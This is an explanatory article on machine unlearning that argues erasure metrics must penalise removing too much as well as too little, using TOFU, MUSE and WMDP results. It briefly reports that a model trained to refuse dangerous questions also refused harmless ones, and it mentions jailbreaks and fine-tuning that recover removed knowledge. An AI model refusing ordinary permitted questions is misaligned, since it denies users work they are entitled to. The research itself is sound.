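# Overshooting in the removal of knowledge from AI models, and why erasure metrics must be two-sided

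## How knowledge is removed from a trained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Developers want to use it to remove private records, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. It can fail by undershooting, where the model still shows some of what it should have lost, or by overshooting, where the model behaves oddly on the removed material, produces nonsense or loses closely related harmless knowledge. The odd behavior may even reveal what was removed. Overshooting is easy to miss because many of the usual scores keep improving as long as the model keeps losing knowledge.

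### Why remove knowledge, and why not retrain

The oldest motive for removing knowledge from a model is privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on that data too, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still debated. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. The researchers doubt that forgetting a former president or a pop star has a clear meaning, since the name appears in so much of the training data.

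Copyright came next. Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles (see the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

The third motive is safety. Developers mostly deal with dangerous requests by training models to refuse them, but users can get around a refusal with a specially written prompt, called a jailbreak. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for removing the dangerous knowledge itself, because a model without knowledge of how to build a weapon can't help a user build one, even when jailbroken.

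The clean way to remove knowledge from a model is to delete the relevant text from the training data and retrain from scratch. Developers cannot delete a single record from the trained model as they would from a database, because the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contain no separate entry for it. But retraining is expensive, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Deletion requests also arrive one at a time, and the GDPR gives a company 30 days to act on each, so if Bob asks 31 days after Alice, the company cannot handle both requests in one run. Outside researchers usually cannot retrain a commercial model at all, because they do not have its training data.

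Preparing for deletions before training can reduce the amount of retraining they require. SISA, a 2021 scheme, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the sub-models that used it. This doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, and Lizzo and Heck judge it rarely practical for modern language models because of the special training set-up and storage it requires. So developers usually take the finished model and train it a little further, with an objective meant to undo part of what it learned. Models retrained without the deleted data now serve mainly as a standard of comparison in experiments small enough to make retraining feasible.

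### Forget, retain and holdout sets

Such experiments need three sets of examples, and the news portion of the benchmark MUSE has all of them. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected BBC articles published after August 2023 and divided them at random into three parts. They then trained an existing language model, LLaMA-2 7B, on two of the parts. The model was released before the articles were published, so they could not have been in its original training data.

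The forget set represents what the model should lose. Here it holds about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of news, including a report that the MP Stuart McDonald had become treasurer of the Scottish National Party. The retain set represents what the model should keep, here another 1.6 million tokens of articles. The holdout set contains articles that resemble those in the forget set but were not in the training data. If unlearning has worked, the model should respond to the McDonald report much as it does to a holdout article.

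Holdout sets matter most for membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to work out whether an example was in its training data. The usual clue is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on that text.

### Removing records and removing a capability

Capability removal is unlearning that targets an ability or a field of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. Unlike the BBC articles, such knowledge does not come as a list that anyone can check, and a model may have pieced it together from many papers and textbooks. Deleting records may not remove the capability, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a single copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce pictures that resemble Spiderman.

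Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean only the removal of an exactly specified set of data, tested against a retrained model. They argue that any other removal follows a policy, and someone has to decide what the policy covers. For example, removing knowledge of bomb-making could mean removing only the step-by-step instructions, or a wide stretch of chemistry as well. The term is generally used more loosely. Xu and colleagues still count requests about facts and capabilities as unlearning, but ask that each such request come with an explicit target and a reference for evaluation. Yoon and colleagues' point about boundaries matters for overshooting, because nobody can judge whether a removal went too far without first specifying where it should have stopped.

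Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable application, because the data points are identifiable. They warn that a model can rebuild a removed capability from the harmless knowledge it kept, which is a reason to remove more than the obviously dangerous material. But they also note that much of biology and computer security serves defenders as well as attackers, and this favors removing less.

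### The main benchmarks

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, went through 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% of them tested their methods with a set of forget questions and a set of retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Four benchmarks recur in the evidence on overshooting:

- TOFU contains 200 fictitious authors, invented with the help of GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To see how far the damage spreads, TOFU also asks about real authors and about general world facts; *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) counts 100 and 117 of these questions.

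- MUSE pairs the BBC news with a second task, the Harry Potter books. There the forget set is the text of the novels, and the retain set is a collection of articles from a fan wiki about them, so the model should lose J. K. Rowling's prose and keep a general acquaintance with the subject.

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model lacks what a malicious user needs. They do not read a high score as proof of danger, because the model might still be unable to put the pieces together.

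- MMLU is a general knowledge test across 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its test set has about 14,000 questions with four options each, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025). In unlearning work it usually serves to show what a model has kept, and its questions on virology and computer security lie closest to what WMDP tries to remove.

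Li and colleagues used the chemistry part of WMDP only to measure hazardous knowledge. They did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### Three families of method

Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and representation misdirection all date from before 2025 and are the starting point for much of what researchers do now. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers and sorts the methods that train the model further by what their objective acts on: particular texts, the whole distribution of predicted words, or the activations inside the model. The first two methods act on texts and the third acts on activations.

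Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. Ordinary training shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on its predictions, while gradient ascent shifts them in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. Lizzo and Heck trace this use of it on language models to Jang and colleagues. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains the rationale. Training on the forget set lowered the loss there, so raising the loss should roughly "revert" that training and leave something like a model that never had the data. The analogy is loose, because gradient ascent does not retrace the steps that training took. The objective also doesn't mark the point where the loss reaches the level it would have had without the forget set. A higher loss always counts as better, and the loss has no upper limit.

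Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a repair for gradient ascent. Like gradient ascent, it pushes down the probability of the text in the forget set, but the push weakens as the model changes. NPO adapts a technique for tuning chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred by people and one rejected. It drops the preferred answers and uses the forget set as the rejected ones. For each forget example, it compares the probability that the current model gives the text with the probability that the original model gave it. As the current probability sinks far below the original one, the push on that example fades away. A setting called β controls this weakening, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. The weakening slows the model's drift but doesn't end it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some drift is unavoidable in any method that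 tries to reverse training. NPO's objective also uses the original model as its reference and doesn't include the retrained model that NPO is supposed to approximate.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) comes from the same paper as WMDP. Its objective uses the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next while processing a text, rather than its final predictions. One part of the objective pushes the activations on forget text away from their normal values, so that later layers receive scrambled input. The other part keeps the activations on retain text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model by penalising the squared distance between them. Li and colleagues took their biology forget text from PubMed research papers and their cybersecurity forget text from GitHub. They kept the WMDP questions out of the training because they wanted a method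 that could remove a whole field of knowledge from limited samples. For retain text they used Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared harmless biology and computing texts, but found that the method worked better when the retain text had little in common with the forget text, since otherwise the model tended to relearn what it had just lost.

### Terms that protect the rest of the model

RMU has its protective part built in. Gradient ascent and NPO do not, and researchers usually add one. Xu and colleagues write the common recipe as a weighted sum for the training program to make as small as possible:

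total loss = λ_f × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss + γ × distance from the original model

The forget loss is the term a method uses to remove the knowledge. In gradient ascent, it is the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set. Some methods instead train the model on a substitute answer, such as "I don't know" or a plausible invention. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, applied alongside the forget loss. The distance term keeps the model close to the original. One common version compares the two models' probabilities for each next word in the retain set, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

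Retain-set training trains the model to predict the actual text, so it may even improve on that text, whereas the KL term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, including its mistakes. When researchers compute both terms on the retain set, as Lee and colleagues did in MUSE, neither directly protects knowledge that the retain set does not cover.

The recipe also covers much of the newer work, but far from all of it. Xu and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026, describe methods that edit single facts or subtract selected components of a model. They also stress that AI agents store information outside the model, in search indexes and long-term memories, where a record can survive after the model has lost it.

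How far a removal goes depends on the three weights, the size of each training step and the number of passes over the forget set, all of which the developer chooses. For gradient ascent and NPO, Lee and colleagues allowed ten passes and stopped earlier if the model's performance on the retain set fell below that of the retrained model. This rule is sensible for an experiment, but a company handling a deletion request cannot follow it, because it requires the retrained model, and a company that had that model would use it instead.

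## What counts as removing too much

After a correct removal, a model usually still gets some questions about the removed document right. A model that never saw the document can get many of the same questions right, because it learned enough from other sources to guess well. If a model gets every question about the document wrong, it has usually lost too much.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied forgetting in small image classifiers. They trained one network to recognise ten celebrities from photographs and another to sort the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. Then they tried to make each network forget 100 images from a single class. The original networks made no errors on those images. Networks retrained without them got 15.3% of the face photos and 19.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. They got the rest right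 because the remaining images in the class had taught them what that person or object looks like. The retrained networks got everything wrong only when the researchers removed the whole class.

Share of the forget set that each network got wrong (%):

| Network | 100 face photos | 100 CIFAR-10 images | A whole CIFAR-10 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained | 15.3 | 19.3 | 100 |
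| Further training with random labels | 6.0 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Noise added to the parameters | 8.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Class deleted from the output layer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Deleting a class from the output layer prevents the network from ever predicting it again. This gives the correct error rate when the whole class must be removed, but it removes far too much when the target is only 100 images. In the CIFAR-10 case, it also made the network misclassify 9.9% of the images it was supposed to keep, roughly the share of one class in ten.

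Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain such results with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right if it trained on that example, minus the probability if it did not. A photo of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model is unlikely to answer "chair" unless it trained on that photo. An ordinary cat photo scores low. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the same subtraction gives 100 − 80.7, so training on them added about 19 points of accuracy, and a correct removal takes away that much and no more. If the model memorised nothing in the forget set, the right response to a deletion request is to leave the model unchanged.

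The amount of knowledge that should survive removal varies widely. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, the original models got 95–100% of the forget questions right, and the retrained models still got 77–82%. With invented facts, which a model cannot pick up elsewhere, a retrained model's score can be close to zero.

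Overshooting is easy to define for a single measurement, such as the error rate on the forget set. Retrained models give a range of values. A removal undershoots if its result falls outside that range on the original model's side, and overshoots if it falls outside on the other side. Where retraining would change nothing, as with most general knowledge, any real loss is overshooting.

### A definition in two directions

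The usual formal definition borrows from differential privacy, the theory of how much a computation reveals about individual records. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, used it to judge a public competition that drew nearly 1,200 teams. Training involves chance, because the parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. Retraining and unlearning therefore each produce a spread of possible models. Let R be a model retrained without the forget set, and U a model trained on everything and then put through unlearning. The unlearning method satisfies the definition if, for every set B of possible models:

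Pr[U in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in B] + δ

Pr[R in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in B] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a little slack. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical. The upper inequality limits how often unlearning may produce a kind of model that retraining rarely produces. The lower one ensures that unlearning also produces the kinds of model that retraining often produces. Yoon and colleagues note that other versions use a single distance between the distributions instead.

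An invented example shows why both inequalities matter. Suppose the forget set is an article about a village election with two candidates, and the test is ten questions that all depend on who won. A retrained model has to guess the winner, so it gets all ten questions right in half of the retraining runs and all ten wrong in the other half. Now suppose an unlearning method produces models that always get all ten wrong, and set e^ε = 2 and δ = 0. The upper inequality is 1 ≤ 2 × 0.5 for the set "all wrong" and 0 ≤ 2 × 0.5 for the set "all right". Both are true, so the method would pass without the lower inequality. But the lower inequality for "all right" is 0.5 ≤ 2 × 0, which is false, so the method fails.

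The upper inequality alone can still rule out some methods. If only one retrained model in ten got everything wrong, the inequality would become 1 ≤ 0.2 and the method would fail. Common practice is weaker. Yoon and colleagues report that the most common sign of success is that the model fails the forget questions. This checks the upper inequality only for sets such as "gets at least six questions right". For a model that never gets anything right, the left-hand side is zero, so the model passes however well the retrained models do.

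The competition organisers turned the definition into a game in which a judge receives a model and guesses whether it was unlearned or retrained. If ε and δ are small, no judge can make both kinds of mistake rare. In the village example, a judge who sees ten right answers can say "retrained" and never be wrong, which makes ε infinite. The organisers estimated ε from both kinds of mistake and kept the larger value, so a difference in either direction counted against a method. They ran the game separately for each forget example, comparing the two groups of models by their confidence in the right answer. Some unlearning methods produced confidence values bunched more tightly than those of retrained models. A judge with a single cut-off could miss this, so the organisers added judges with two cut-offs.

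### Four things that can overshoot

Nobody can check every possible set of models, so researchers measure particular properties. Four matter for overshooting: behaviour on the removed material, the form of the answers, knowledge near the target, and internal states. A removal can go wrong on one of these and still match the retrained model on the others.

The BBC report on Stuart McDonald's appointment as treasurer of the Scottish National Party is again a useful example. Suppose that models retrained without it pick McDonald about a quarter of the time when asked to choose the treasurer from a list of four MPs, and name some politician from the party when given no list. An unlearned model that never picks McDonald overshoots on the removed material, even if it writes well and retains all the other knowledge it should. Never picking him may even reveal what was removed, an instance of the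 Streisand effect, in which hiding something draws attention to it.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) report a case in which image classifiers had to forget a whole class. On a membership-inference test, the original model scored 81.1% and a retrained model 26.3%, while two unlearning methods, Amnesiac and SSD, scored 4.2% and 4.9%. The retrained model and the two unlearned ones all got none of the forgotten class right, and their accuracy on retained images differed by less than 1.5 points. Amnesiac and SSD therefore went far past the retrained model on the membership test, even though their accuracy was about the same. Yong and colleagues still count a lower membership score as stronger forgetting.

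Even a close match in accuracy is weak evidence, because an average can hide differences between individual examples. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) removed individual images from a CIFAR-100 classifier. The retrained model got 69.5% of them right, and one unlearning method came fairly close, with 74.9%. But the two models were easy to distinguish with a test applied to each image separately, which scored 89 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

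Removal can also damage the form of a model's answers. A model might pick McDonald from the list a quarter of the time, as it should, but respond to the open question with a row of repeated characters or a refusal. A simple count of right answers scores this as zero, the same as naming the wrong politician. When Khan and colleagues applied NPO with large training steps, they saw a mild version of this problem, in which some of the model's answers listed several option letters at once. A lenient rule that accepted any answer containing the right letter gave an accuracy of 90%, but the model's most probable letter was right only 67% of the time.

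Removal can also damage knowledge near the target. A model could respond to every question about McDonald's appointment exactly as a retrained model would, but no longer be able to explain what a party treasurer does.

Yong and colleagues prove that a model can give the same output as a retrained model on every example in the data and still have different activations. For example, doubling every activation in the last hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the output unchanged. Such a difference is unrelated to forgetting, so the researchers used a similarity score that ignores uniform rescaling. On the forgotten class, retrained models scored 0.80 on average when compared with one another. The original model scored 0.58 against them and SSD 0.60, so SSD had barely moved the internal states towards those of retrained models. Amnesiac scored 0.09, which is a clear overshoot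 because the removal left the model much less like a retrained one than it had been before.

Khan and colleagues found the same kind of split on a larger scale. Of 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on retained questions, 132 moved closer to the retrained model in their scores, but 159 moved away from it in their activations. These figures are harder to interpret because each setting had only one retrained model, so nobody knows how far apart two retrained models would have been.

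### Hard cases for the standard

Retraining involves chance, so the standard has to be a population of retrained models. Golatkar and colleagues report an average error rate of 19.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The 23.3% they got by adding noise is within one standard deviation of that average, so it is no evidence of overshooting.

Yong and colleagues built such a population from ten retrained models. They compared every pair and resampled the ten models 10,000 times to find the range of normal variation on six measures of internal states. For similarity on the forgotten class, the range was 0.777 to 0.836. An unlearned model counted as different if it fell outside the range at least 95% of the time. Six of the seven unlearning methods produced models that differed on all six measures, and the seventh differed on four and was inconclusive on two. As a control,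 the researchers tested another retrained model kept out of the population. It looked normal on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, which is good evidence that the test does not flag every new model. However, a model inside the range may still differ in some way that nobody measured. Ten retraining runs are also practical for a small image classifier but rarely for a large language model.

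Another problem is that the effect of unlearning depends on the order of a model's training stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows this with models trained on the same four datasets in four different orders. The researchers applied the same unlearning procedure to the dataset that had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if that dataset had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. The same procedure could easily undershoot on one model and overshoot on the other, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did, because the researchers didn't compare the results with retrained models.

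Yu and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent drives two models trained in different orders apart exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to one retrained model. Giving each training order its own retrained model would not solve this, because the distance between the two targets would stay fixed while the unlearned models kept moving apart. Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for methods that use only the forget set. Their result does not cover methods that also train on retained data. Evaluators can still use a retrained model to check whether a particular removal went too far, because the result concerns only what methods can reach.

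A fact in the forget set may also appear in the retain set. For example, a newspaper may want its report of an earthquake removed, while Wikipedia describes the same earthquake. The retrained model would still know about the earthquake, so unlearning should remove only the newspaper's wording and exclusive details. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DUSK* with 120 invented professors described in five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. The researchers tried to remove one document and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct text. The retrained model scored 5.2 on the 12 professors who should disappear and 98.3 on the 60 who should stay. Gradient ascent scored 24.3 and 50.7, so it removed too little about the 12 and too much about the 60. The other eight methods also made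 both errors.

Some of that damage comes from the experiment's design. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the model's score on professors found only in the retained documents fell below 70, compared with 84.8 for the retrained model. But this stopping rule does not explain why most methods damaged the shared facts more than the facts about those professors.

A removal can take away an ability without overshooting. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that became good at mathematics by training on another company's worked solutions without permission. If a model retrained without those solutions would be worse at mathematics, a correct removal must make the unlearned model worse too. Collateral forgetting includes only the losses that retraining would have avoided.

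Whether a model has removed too much depends on what the forget set stands for. In their 2026 paper, Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals. "Untraining" removes the effect of the listed examples, so its standard is a model retrained without them. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept that the examples illustrate, so its standard is a model retrained without any example of that concept. In the CIFAR-10 results, a network that can no longer recognise any member of a class has overshot if the request covered only 100 images, but has removed the right amount if those images stood for the whole class. Capabilities often come with no such list of examples to leave out of retraining, so the right score for a model that has lost a dangerous capability must be justified separately.

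### When the owner wants silence

Retrained behaviour can also seem the wrong standard to the person who asked for the removal. The private person in the earlier example, who appears in one Wikipedia article, does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. A model retrained without the article may generate a false biography, or it may still give the facts because another site copied them. Either response would meet the standard without giving the person what they wanted. A refusal would suit them better, but it counts as overshooting if a retrained model would have answered.

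Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can do both of these things, and that a deployment often only needs the model to stay silent. They reply that silence is a different goal from deletion, which guarantees neither true answers nor silence. Someone who wants the model to stay silent even about facts in legitimately retained data is choosing a policy, and should judge the model by how well it follows that policy.

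This seems right, but a model can still overshoot. The policy has to specify which questions the model should decline, and the model should otherwise behave as before. If it also refuses to discuss the person's home town, it has gone too far by the policy's own standard. Xu and colleagues also note that refusal alone does not establish that the data has been removed. A developer who must both delete a person's data and make the model decline certain questions about them needs to compare the model with retrained models before adding the refusals, then check afterwards that it declines the right questions and no others.

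## What a model should score once a dangerous capability is gone

In the first version of their paper on WMDP, Li and colleagues used CUT, a forerunner of RMU, to remove dangerous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an openly available chatbot. Its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Without a retrained model for comparison, these results don't show whether CUT removed the right amount of knowledge, even though they look like a success.

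Researchers therefore have to choose whether to aim for the lowest possible score, for 25%, or for their best estimate of what a model trained without the dangerous data would score.

### Zero, chance or ignorance

Results tables often put a downward arrow beside WMDP accuracy, which makes zero the ideal. The safety score in *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) has the same ideal, because it measures the share of the original model's WMDP accuracy that has been lost. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models tested, originally got 79.2% of the biology questions right. If it guessed at random after the removal, its safety score would be 0.68. A version trained to refuse dangerous questions got only 1.9% right, for a safety score of 0.98, although a model that refuses a question may retain far more knowledge than one that guesses. That version also refused harmless questions, and its average on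 a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 47.9%.

Fewer right answers don't always mean less danger, either. Lee, Han and Yun also had the models answer the biology questions without answer options. The model got 8.4% right after RMU and 2.5% after NPO. But at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8% of the RMU model's responses and 16.9% of the NPO model's. The difference in hazardous responses is small and comes from a single run of each, but they clearly didn't fall along with the number of right answers.

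A target of 25% at least has a rationale. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a retrained model as its standard. When that model's score is unavailable, the paper uses an estimate, and it suggests that this can be the score from random guessing in classification-style tests. This works if every question depends on the removed knowledge and the wording gives no clues to the answer.

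Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, gave TOFU's questions about invented authors to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that had never trained on those authors. It still got more than 63% right. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background, and she draws on it in only one of the six options. Easley and Farquhar removed such questions before running their experiments. If the questions had been left in, a researcher who reduced a model's score to chance would have pushed it far below the score of a model that knew nothing about the authors.

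Li and colleagues said they aimed for a "novice-like" level of hazardous knowledge. CUT takes the model's activations for a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing", subtracts its activations for the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "a novice", and pushes the model in the resulting direction. A novice is a sensible standard, but a human novice knows how to compress a file and can often rule out a silly option, so a novice-like score should be higher than 25%.

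### A target for WMDP

Easley and Farquhar estimated how much higher. Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a dangerous instruction as though it were a harmless one, and they wanted to know when to call the result good enough. They read a sample of 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file, and another asks which program compresses files. Gemma 2 9B began with 58% on the whole test. If an ideal removal leaves it guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and still getting 58% of the harmless ones, its score should be:

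(20 × 58% + 108 × 25%) / 128 ≈ 30%

Easley and Farquhar think this figure is low, because the harmless questions tend to be basic. Gemma correctly answered all three of the examples they print. If it answered every harmless question correctly, the ideal score would be 37%. On that assumption, a model that scores 25% has lost the harmless knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge.

The range is rough. With a sample of only 128 questions, the share of harmless ones could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, so the 30% could be 28–32% and the 37% could be 32–41%. Other readers might also sort the questions differently. The calculation assumes that a model without the dangerous knowledge can only guess at the other 108 questions, but the TOFU result casts doubt on that. Any clues in the questions' wording would also raise the target.

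A score inside the range is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed well. LIRA finished at 37%, but Easley and Farquhar had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%, so the score is a result of the stopping rule. RMU brought the same model to about 34%, also inside the range, but the model's written answers often contained strings of nonsense.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked whether the forget texts supplied with WMDP teach the answers to its questions. They searched the texts for the longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches, and only one was a real match. It concerned a command in a hacking tool called Empire, which the texts demonstrate with a slightly different setting. Another match linked a question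 about Windows passwords to a passage about graphics memory on Android phones, because the answer and the passage both contained the word "special".

One in five of 46.1% is about 9%, and Hu and colleagues estimate that the texts teach the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are far too few to settle the number. The search could also have missed real connections, because it ignored words of fewer than seven letters and a text can teach a fact in different words. Hu and colleagues support their estimate with the results of their own method, which works on individual words in the forget texts and lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3–5 points, but a weak method would produce the same small drop.

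If the estimate is even roughly right, the target score depends heavily on what the forget set represents. Suppose the request covers only the supplied texts, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". If 15% of the questions depend on those texts, a model without them would guess on those questions and do as well as before on the rest. Gemma's score would fall by about 5 points if it had been answering 58% of the text-dependent questions correctly, and by about 11 points if it had been answering all of them correctly.

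| Aim of the removal | Target for a model that began at 58% |
|---|---|
| No right answers | 0% |
| Guessing on every question | 25% |
| Guessing on dangerous questions, no loss on harmless ones | 30–37% |
| No effect left from the supplied texts | 47–53% |

People who use WMDP nearly always want to remove the capability, so the third row fits their purpose best. Hu and colleagues accept that the benchmark is useful for this, but they warn that a very low score can come from either removing the dangerous knowledge or disrupting the whole field, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

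### Scores below chance

Suppose a model picks the right option on only 5% of four-option questions. A user who knows this can discard the model's pick and guess among the other three, and will be right 95 / 3 = 31.7% of the time, compared with 25% when guessing without the model. If the model is never right, the figure rises to 33.3%. The model can avoid the right option this reliably only if something in it still distinguishes that option from the others.

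A model that scores below chance gives its user only a modest advantage, but it has kept more information than that advantage suggests. Information theory measures, in bits, how much an answer reduces uncertainty. On four-option questions, if the wrong picks are spread evenly over the wrong options, a model with 5% accuracy provides about 0.21 bits per question, almost exactly as much as a model with 50% accuracy. The second model is more useful to someone with a single question because its pick is right half the time. But both models' picks carry information about the answers, while the picks of a model at 25% carry none. Pushing the score from 25% down to 5% therefore moves the model away from ignorance.

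Small differences from 25% can be due to luck. For n questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). WMDP has 1,987 cybersecurity questions and 1,273 biology questions, which gives standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2 points, so a guesser will usually score between 23% and 27% on either part. Zephyr's 24.9% on cybersecurity after CUT is consistent with guessing, but its 29.3% on biology is about three and a half standard errors above 25%. On a sample of 128 questions, the standard error is 3.8 points, so even 18% would be consistent with guessing.

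A model with no knowledge of the subject may still score well below this range because it favours one letter. If it always answers A, its score is the share of questions whose right answer is A, which could be 21%. The formula for the standard error doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a separate guess on each question. An evaluator can check for it by shuffling the options and running the test several times. The score will then average 25% if the model favours a letter, but stay below that if the model avoids the right answer. Easley and Farquhar point out that if low accuracy alone were enough, teaching a model to answer A to everything would count as unlearning.

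Refusals can also explain very low scores. Lee, Han and Yun trained five models to refuse dangerous questions, and these scored between 1.8% and 7.5% on WMDP's biology questions. The trick of discarding the model's pick doesn't work on a refusal, which contains no pick. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next word and counting the highest as its answer, even if the model would have written a refusal. Easley and Farquhar do the same but first add together the probabilities of variants such as "a" and "A", which they found sometimes changes the answer.

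Finally, the model may be broken. After Lee, Han and Yun applied NPO to Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 18.7% on the biology questions, five standard errors below chance. But its score also fell from 73.2% to 16.8% on the MMLU subjects it was supposed to keep. Learning to avoid dangerous answers would not explain why it also missed ordinary questions. Most likely, Phi-4 often failed to give a valid letter.

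### The case for removing more than necessary

Under the target scores above, removing too much is as bad as removing too little. That is often reasonable for a private record, but if the knowledge is how to start a pandemic, a developer may decide that leaving any of it in the model is much worse than losing some other biology knowledge, and deliberately remove more than the target requires.

A standard result in decision theory applies when a developer is unsure how far the removal must go. Let L be the harm from each unit of dangerous knowledge left behind, and U the harm from each unit of useful knowledge lost by going too far. The expected total harm is lowest when the probability of having stopped too early is U / (U + L). If L equals U, that probability is 50%. If L is 99 times U, it is 1%, so the developer will almost always remove more than was needed. Real harm rarely grows this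 evenly, but a larger L relative to U still favors removing more.

WMDP itself includes a margin of this kind, because Li and colleagues want removing the milder knowledge it tests to remove the most dangerous knowledge too. They checked this on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after CUT, so removing the milder knowledge also seems to have removed the more dangerous knowledge.

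The risk of tampering is another reason to go further. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it on new texts, and a little training often brings removed knowledge back. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder by suppressing knowledge while the model is first being trained. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They first filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

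This experiment includes a baseline that capability removal usually lacks: a model trained only on the filtered text, which shows roughly how a model behaves if it has seen very little medicine. The filter caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but more than half of what it removed was not medical, so the comparison is imperfect. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to the filtered model after training. They tested each model by training it on medical papers from PubMed and counting the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

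Results for the largest models, with each loss given relative to the model trained on unfiltered text:

| Model | Loss on PubMed papers | Loss on general text | Loss on general questions | Loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to catch up (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.05 | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
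| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | +8.04 | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

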